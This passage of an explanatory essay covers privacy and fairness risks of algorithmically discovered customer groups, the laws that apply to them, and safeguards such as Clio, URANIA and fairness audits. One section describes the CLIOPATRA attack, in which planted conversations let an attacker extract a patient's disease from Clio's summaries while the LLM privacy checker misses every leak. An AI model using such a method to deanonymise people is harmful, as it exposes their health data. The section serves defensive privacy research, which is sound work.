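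In 2024, campaign groups used the law against LinkedIn, which let advertisers target users by the LinkedIn groups they had joined. Membership can reveal someone's politics or religion even if no advertiser asks about either. LinkedIn withdrew the option in the EU after the Commission requested information. The case shows that regulators can apply the ban to proxies, but LinkedIn groups have user-chosen names that anyone can read. A lookalike audience has no name, so a regulator would first have to find out what its members share.

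The EU has had stricter rules for political advertisements since October 2025. Online campaigns may target people only with data collected from those people, and only if they have consented separately to its use for political advertising. Campaigns can therefore no longer use lists bought from data brokers. They also may not use special-category data for profiling. Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU, arguing that the rules were unworkable. If the parties reprimanded in Berlin repeated their 2021 campaign now, they would break these rules as well as the GDPR.

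### California and Japan

California's privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes, whereas Europe left this question to judges. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose its internally generated inferences to consumers who ask what it knows about them, even if it drew the inferences from public records, though it can keep its algorithm secret. An online shop in California would have to tell the customer, if she asked, that it had labelled her as recently starting medication.

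Under California's privacy law, a shopper might not be able to make a shop delete a label it has given her, because the right to deletion covers information that the business collected from her, and the shop inferred the label itself. The law also exempts data that banks handle under federal financial-privacy rules, so many of the labels a Californian bank gives its customers could fall outside it.

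Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information applies to the Japanese bank because tags attached to identifiable customers are personal information there too. A business must generally obtain consent before acquiring especially sensitive information, such as someone's medical history or beliefs. The regulator's guidelines exclude from this category information that only allows someone to infer these things, such as purchases or loans of religious books. The European Court took nearly the opposite approach in *OT*. A European bank that tagged a customer as ill because of payments to a clinic would probably be processing health data, while under Japan's general rules the payments might not count as especially sensitive information.

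Separate guidelines for Japan's financial sector are stricter and restrict the use of information about health and sex life. It is less clear whether they cover such information when a model infers it from payments to a shop.

The general guidelines also require a business that analyses people's behaviour to describe its purpose clearly enough for those people to foresee the analysis. A bank could comply by announcing that it studies transactions to recommend products, without telling a customer that it has labelled her a "financially-literate middle-aged retail investor". The Act prohibits using personal information in ways that could encourage unlawful or unjust conduct, but it has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. If software refused a customer because of a tag, she could not rely on the Act to demand that a person decide instead.

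## Safeguards and how well they work

The law does not restrict many uses of discovered groups, so people often depend on protections that operators build into their systems. Operators have put much of their effort into keeping individuals from being identified. Clio, which Anthropic uses to group conversations with Claude, is a well-documented example.

### Keeping individuals out of the results

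Clio has four layers of protection. The model that summarises each conversation is instructed to leave out private details. The software then discards every cluster that falls below a minimum number of accounts and conversations. The model that names the remaining clusters gets the same instruction as the first. Finally, another model rates each description from 1 to 5 for privacy and removes those that score badly. *Clio* defines "private" broadly, to include facts about a 15-person business or a village of 100 people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, nothing private reached the final descriptions.

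In 2026 Anthropic asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results of its pilot with outside researchers. The team had two weeks and $1,000 worth of Claude use. Anthropic reports that the team could not identify any users. The team did match one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since nobody could tell who had used the project, but it plans to raise its thresholds substantially.

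Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on Clio in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats, to which they added invented medical chats. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and could read the finished descriptions. The attacker extracted the patient's disease in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

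The 65% comes from a version built on Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attacker answered in only 17% of cases, though every answer was right. Larger data sets also helped. With 100,000 chats, the Claude version leaked 2% of the diseases, even to an attacker who knew five symptoms. Most worryingly, when Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's final check 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, it flagged none of them. Using a stronger model for the check made no difference.

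Anthropic considers people who plant conversations in its threat model, which sets out the attackers it defends against. It describes such an attack as possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", because the attacker would not know a study's question or dates until afterwards and random sampling would discard most of the planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could now learn a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not cover this attacker. They also think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

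Both results can be right, because the Imperial team could only read finished descriptions, while the attacker in *CLIOPATRA* could influence what went into them. Anthropic has a good practical argument that sampling protects users. If a study draws one conversation in a thousand, any particular conversation has a 0.1% chance of being in it. But that protection depends on the size of Claude's traffic, and a clinic that copied the design for a few thousand patients would not have it. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic arranged the audit of its own system, and *CLIOPATRA* has an author who works at Google Research and helped design an alternative to Clio.

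### A mathematical guarantee

The alternative, URANIA, relies on *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an operator publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, define it like this:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

*M* is the whole process that turns conversations into published descriptions, including some deliberate randomness. The data sets *x* and *x′* are identical except that one contains an extra conversation, and *E* is any possible set of results. A smaller *ε* means more privacy, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. With *ε* at 1, a result that had a 1% chance without a woman's conversation can have at most about a 2.7% chance with it, so somebody who sees that result learns little about whether her conversation was in the data. With *ε* at 5, a 0.1% chance could rise to almost 15%.

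URANIA adds random noise wherever it uses the conversations. It finds cluster centres with a noisy version of *k*-means, makes a noisy count of each cluster's members, and skips clusters whose count is too low. A language model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest counts. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on whether that model follows instructions.

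URANIA's protection makes many topics disappear. Liu and colleagues compared the topics in its descriptions with those from a simplified, unprotected version of Clio. The first column of the table shows the total *ε* for all the steps.

| Total *ε* | Topic coverage (1 is complete) |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.907 |
| 17 | 0.723 |
| 14 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.078 |

About 300 clusters remained at the strictest setting, compared with 3,700 at the loosest. A language model acting as judge preferred URANIA's cluster descriptions to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of cases, although it gave both very low marks. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics vanish first. Rare topics seem most likely to, because the same amount of noise distorts a small count more than a large one. An operator looking for unnoticed problems would want to see those rare topics.

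Even a loose privacy guarantee helped against the attack on Clio. With *ε* at 25 and Claude models, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, but Annamalai and colleagues consider that setting too weak for real use. URANIA also protects each conversation separately, so the *ε* for a user with ten conversations in the data is ten times as high. Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee for whole users to future work.

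Google researchers already use URANIA. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of image generation, says that URANIA's descriptions won't contain private data even if the keywords do. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee this, because it only limits probabilities, and the limit depends on *ε*. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with formal guarantees, notes that earlier work mostly publishes one attribute at a time. Results published that way could show how many users are older and how many are migrants, but not what older migrant women are asking for.

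### What hiding individuals leaves untouched

In a standard example of differential privacy's limits, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it raises premiums for all smokers, including those who took no part. Differential privacy allows this because the study would have found the same thing without any one participant.

Likewise, perfect privacy for every past customer would not protect a new customer from the medication label if she buys one of the 84 products, because she was not in the original data.

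Bun, Carmosino and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* that taking part in a study should not, by itself, change how people treat the participant. To test this, they split a data set into two random halves, build a predictor from the first, and compare its predictions about both. If it labels people in the first half as having a cognitive disability more often than similar people in the second, releasing the data has harmed them. Differentially private releases automatically meet this condition to some degree. But a predictor that marked people in both halves for worse treatment at the same rate would pass.

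In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) point out that a hiring system trained with differential privacy could still learn the secrets of new applicants, which they would call a privacy harm. They also asked 400 students about software that makes inferences about people for use in education or hiring. The students expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation when software used demographic or personality data, but they were much less inclined to regard such data as private.

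Anthropic's threat model excludes this kind of harm. Anthropic does not treat the discovery that some Claude users are job hunting as a privacy harm, and says researchers should deal with group privacy when they design and approve a study. This is reasonable for published percentages, which nobody can use to contact the job hunters, but a shop can contact the customers in its database. An aggregation threshold of 1,000 people would hide each member of a group, but it would also guarantee that every group the shop keeps is large enough to advertise to.

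### Leaving a trait out of the system

Some designers decide in advance that their system should not infer certain traits. Mitsuhashi and colleagues left sexual orientation out of their bank system on ethical grounds and dropped the question about it from the Amazon customer survey they used for testing. But the exclusion is narrow, because the bank's tags still cover medical care and life events, and the Amazon version produced the medication and therapy labels, even though European law protects health data as strictly as data on sexual orientation.

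If a system excludes sexual orientation, staff can't pull up a list of gay customers by choosing a tag, and neither can a thief or a hostile government that obtains the database. But, as with any deleted trait, software may recover the information from the remaining data, and better models recover more of it. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel tested this with 58,000 volunteers' Facebook "likes". Given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so removing those pages would have changed little.

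A memoir in the Amazon data led the language model to write "undergoing a significant personal identity re-evaluation", which could describe a divorce, a religious conversion or somebody coming out. Mitsuhashi and colleagues did not measure whether their tags reveal sexual orientation, and dropping the survey question about it removed the easiest way to check. They could have kept the answers for one test, without creating a tag from them, and reported how well the remaining tags predicted them. An operator that wants to keep its tags from revealing a sensitive trait, and not just remove the trait's own tag, needs a test like this, which requires handling the sensitive data once.

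### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

A lender that finds a proxy for race among its data normally deletes it and accepts somewhat worse predictions. Sharma proposes a middle course, a *feature adjuster*, which alters the feature so that it reveals less about group membership. For each person, a small model looks at the other features and calculates a number to add to the suspect one. During training, it tries to minimise

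$$D(x_p + g(X_o), Z) + \lambda \lVert g(X_o) \rVert$$

Here *x<sub>p</sub>* is the suspect feature, *X<sub>o</sub>* the person's other features, *g* the adjuster and *Z* membership of the protected group. *D* measures how concentrated that group is in any one region of the adjusted feature's values, as in Sharma's proxy test. The second term penalises large changes, and *λ* sets how heavily. The lender needs data on race to train the adjuster but not to run it afterwards.

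Sharma tried this on Californian census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the racial category "some other race alone", which made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of people without a high-school diploma.

| Version of the education feature | Highest share of the group in any region | AUC gained compared with deleting it |
|---|---|---|
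| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Strong adjustment | 14.0% | 0.0052 |

The medium adjustment removed most of the concentration and kept about three-quarters of the feature's value for prediction. Random noise did far worse at both. But deleting education lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887, so the model would rank about one more pair of people in a hundred wrongly, which many lenders could accept. The adjuster matters more for stronger predictors. In Sharma's artificial data, deleting the most useful proxies hurt prediction four or five times as much, and adjusting them kept 68% to 90% of their value for prediction.

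The method adjusts one feature at a time, so several adjusted features together could still reveal race. The adjuster also depends on the other features containing some information about race. A discovered segment such as "late-evening shoppers who make frequent small transfers" is a yes-or-no tag, and an adjuster would turn it into a number that varies with each customer's other records. The lender could use that number in a credit score, but the label would no longer describe it, and a refused applicant would get an explanation that is even harder to understand.

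### Looking for harmed groups that nobody listed

Auditors usually compare men with women and one ethnic group with another. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), by Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu, shows that a system can pass every such comparison and still treat people in a particular combination of groups very badly. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants of each kind in this table.

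| | Women | Men | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% approved | 0% approved | 50% |
| Minority | 0% approved | 100% approved | 50% |
| Approved overall | 50% | 50% | |

A lender could refuse every minority woman, yet an auditor who checked sex and ethnicity separately could find perfect equality. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Ten yes-or-no traits, each of which a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore, produce 59,048 groups to check, and some will look badly treated by chance.

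Kearns and his co-authors therefore use a learning algorithm to search for the worst-treated group. They multiply a group's share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, and set a limit on the result. They proved that the search is computationally hard in the worst case, although it worked reasonably well on real data. Weighting by size keeps the auditor from focusing on tiny groups, but it also hides some serious cases. If the lender in the earlier example refuses all 500 members of its late-evening segment and approves the other 99,500 applicants, the result is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005, which would pass a limit of 0.01.

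*Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed in 2018, looks for groups about whom a model is wrong. A score is calibrated if, among people with a predicted 10% risk of default, about 10% do default. Multicalibration requires this inside every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. In its simplest form, for every group *S* and score *v*,

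$$\left|\,E[\,y - f(x) \mid f(x) = v,\ x \in S\,]\,\right| \le \alpha$$

where *f(x)* is the predicted risk, *y* is 1 if the person defaults and 0 if not, and *α* is the permitted error. An algorithm finds a group and score that break the rule, corrects the predictions there, and repeats. Each correction reduces the model's overall squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end, and the model becomes more accurate along the way.

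That helps people whose risk the model overestimates, but more accurate predictions can hurt a group that past disadvantage has made poorer. In one version of the lender's case, minority applicants default at a rate of 10% and others at 4%, whether or not they are in the segment. The lender uses only the segment, so it scores people in it at 6.2% and everyone else at 4.2%. A multicalibrated model that took ethnicity into account would score every minority applicant at 10%. If the lender refused anyone scored above 6%, switching to that model would increase the number of minority applicants refused from 185 to all 3,000, even though multicalibration had worked as intended.

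Other auditors look for unfairness using clustering, the same technique that discovers groups. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit built a clustering tool for this, and Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a known scandal in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, scored students by their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents, and used the scores to help decide whose grants to check for fraud. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

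The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly splits the cluster in which outcomes vary most, until further splits would make the clusters too small. It then checks the differences between clusters on a fifth of the data, which it had set aside. It needs no data about ethnicity. For 214,599 students in 2014, it produced three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
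|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The third column is weak evidence for the tool, which was almost bound to find clusters with different scores because it grouped students by the same three facts that DUO used to calculate the scores. Only the last column points to discrimination, and the tool could not supply it. Holstege and colleagues estimated each cluster's make-up from totals by students' origin, which DUO had requested from the national statistics office. They say that the tool can only start an investigation. The smallest cluster size they considered was 5,000 students, so a harmed group as small as the lender's segment would not have appeared.

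Confirming that a group suffers discrimination usually requires sensitive data, which data-protection law discourages organisations from collecting. The EU AI Act makes an exception when such data is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, but Holstege and colleagues note that lawyers are unsure how this fits with the GDPR. The worry about collecting sensitive data is justified, since the Dutch tax authority used the nationality data it held as a fraud criterion.

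The student case suggests a way to reduce the risk. The statistics office provided only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people, so neither DUO nor the auditors received a list of students by origin. This arrangement needs a trusted body that already holds the data. Most countries have only partial data on ethnicity or birthplace, and almost none on sexual orientation. The auditors could also estimate how many students of each background were in a cluster, but couldn't tell whether two students in the same cluster fared differently because of their origin.

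### Whether people look at their labels

An operator could also show people their labels and let them object. Facebook has long had a page that lists the interests and traits it has assigned to a user for advertising. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked 963 American users to look at theirs, and 74% had not known the list existed. Among users whose page contained categories, 59% said the categories described them accurately and 27% said they did not. About half were uncomfortable that Facebook had made such a list.

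Few people use the advertising industry's own controls. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that users who had opted out of targeting through the industry's programme accounted for only 0.23% of advertisements shown in the United States. This does not mean that everyone else was happy to be targeted. When Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track people in 2021, a majority refused, by most estimates. Apple's users had to answer a question, while people could use the industry's programme only if they learned that it existed and looked for it.

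A tool can also mislead the people who do find it. Athanasios Andreou and colleagues reported in 2018 that Facebook's explanations of why someone was seeing an advertisement included at most one of the attributes the advertiser had chosen, usually the most common one. An advertiser that targeted people by a sensitive trait could hide that trait by adding a more common one. A bank could mislead a customer in the same way, even by accident, if it showed her the tag "health-conscious self-care" but left out a narrower tag that had determined her offers.

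If the Japanese bank's app listed a customer's tags, she could read them in a minute. She could say that "education-investing parent" is wrong because she was paying a tutor for a neighbour's child, and the bank would then have better data about her. Correction doesn't help a customer who objects to an accurate label. If he enters something false, he spoils the bank's records and may lose offers he wanted. He needs a button for leaving the group, and the bank would have to stop its software from putting him back after his next payment.
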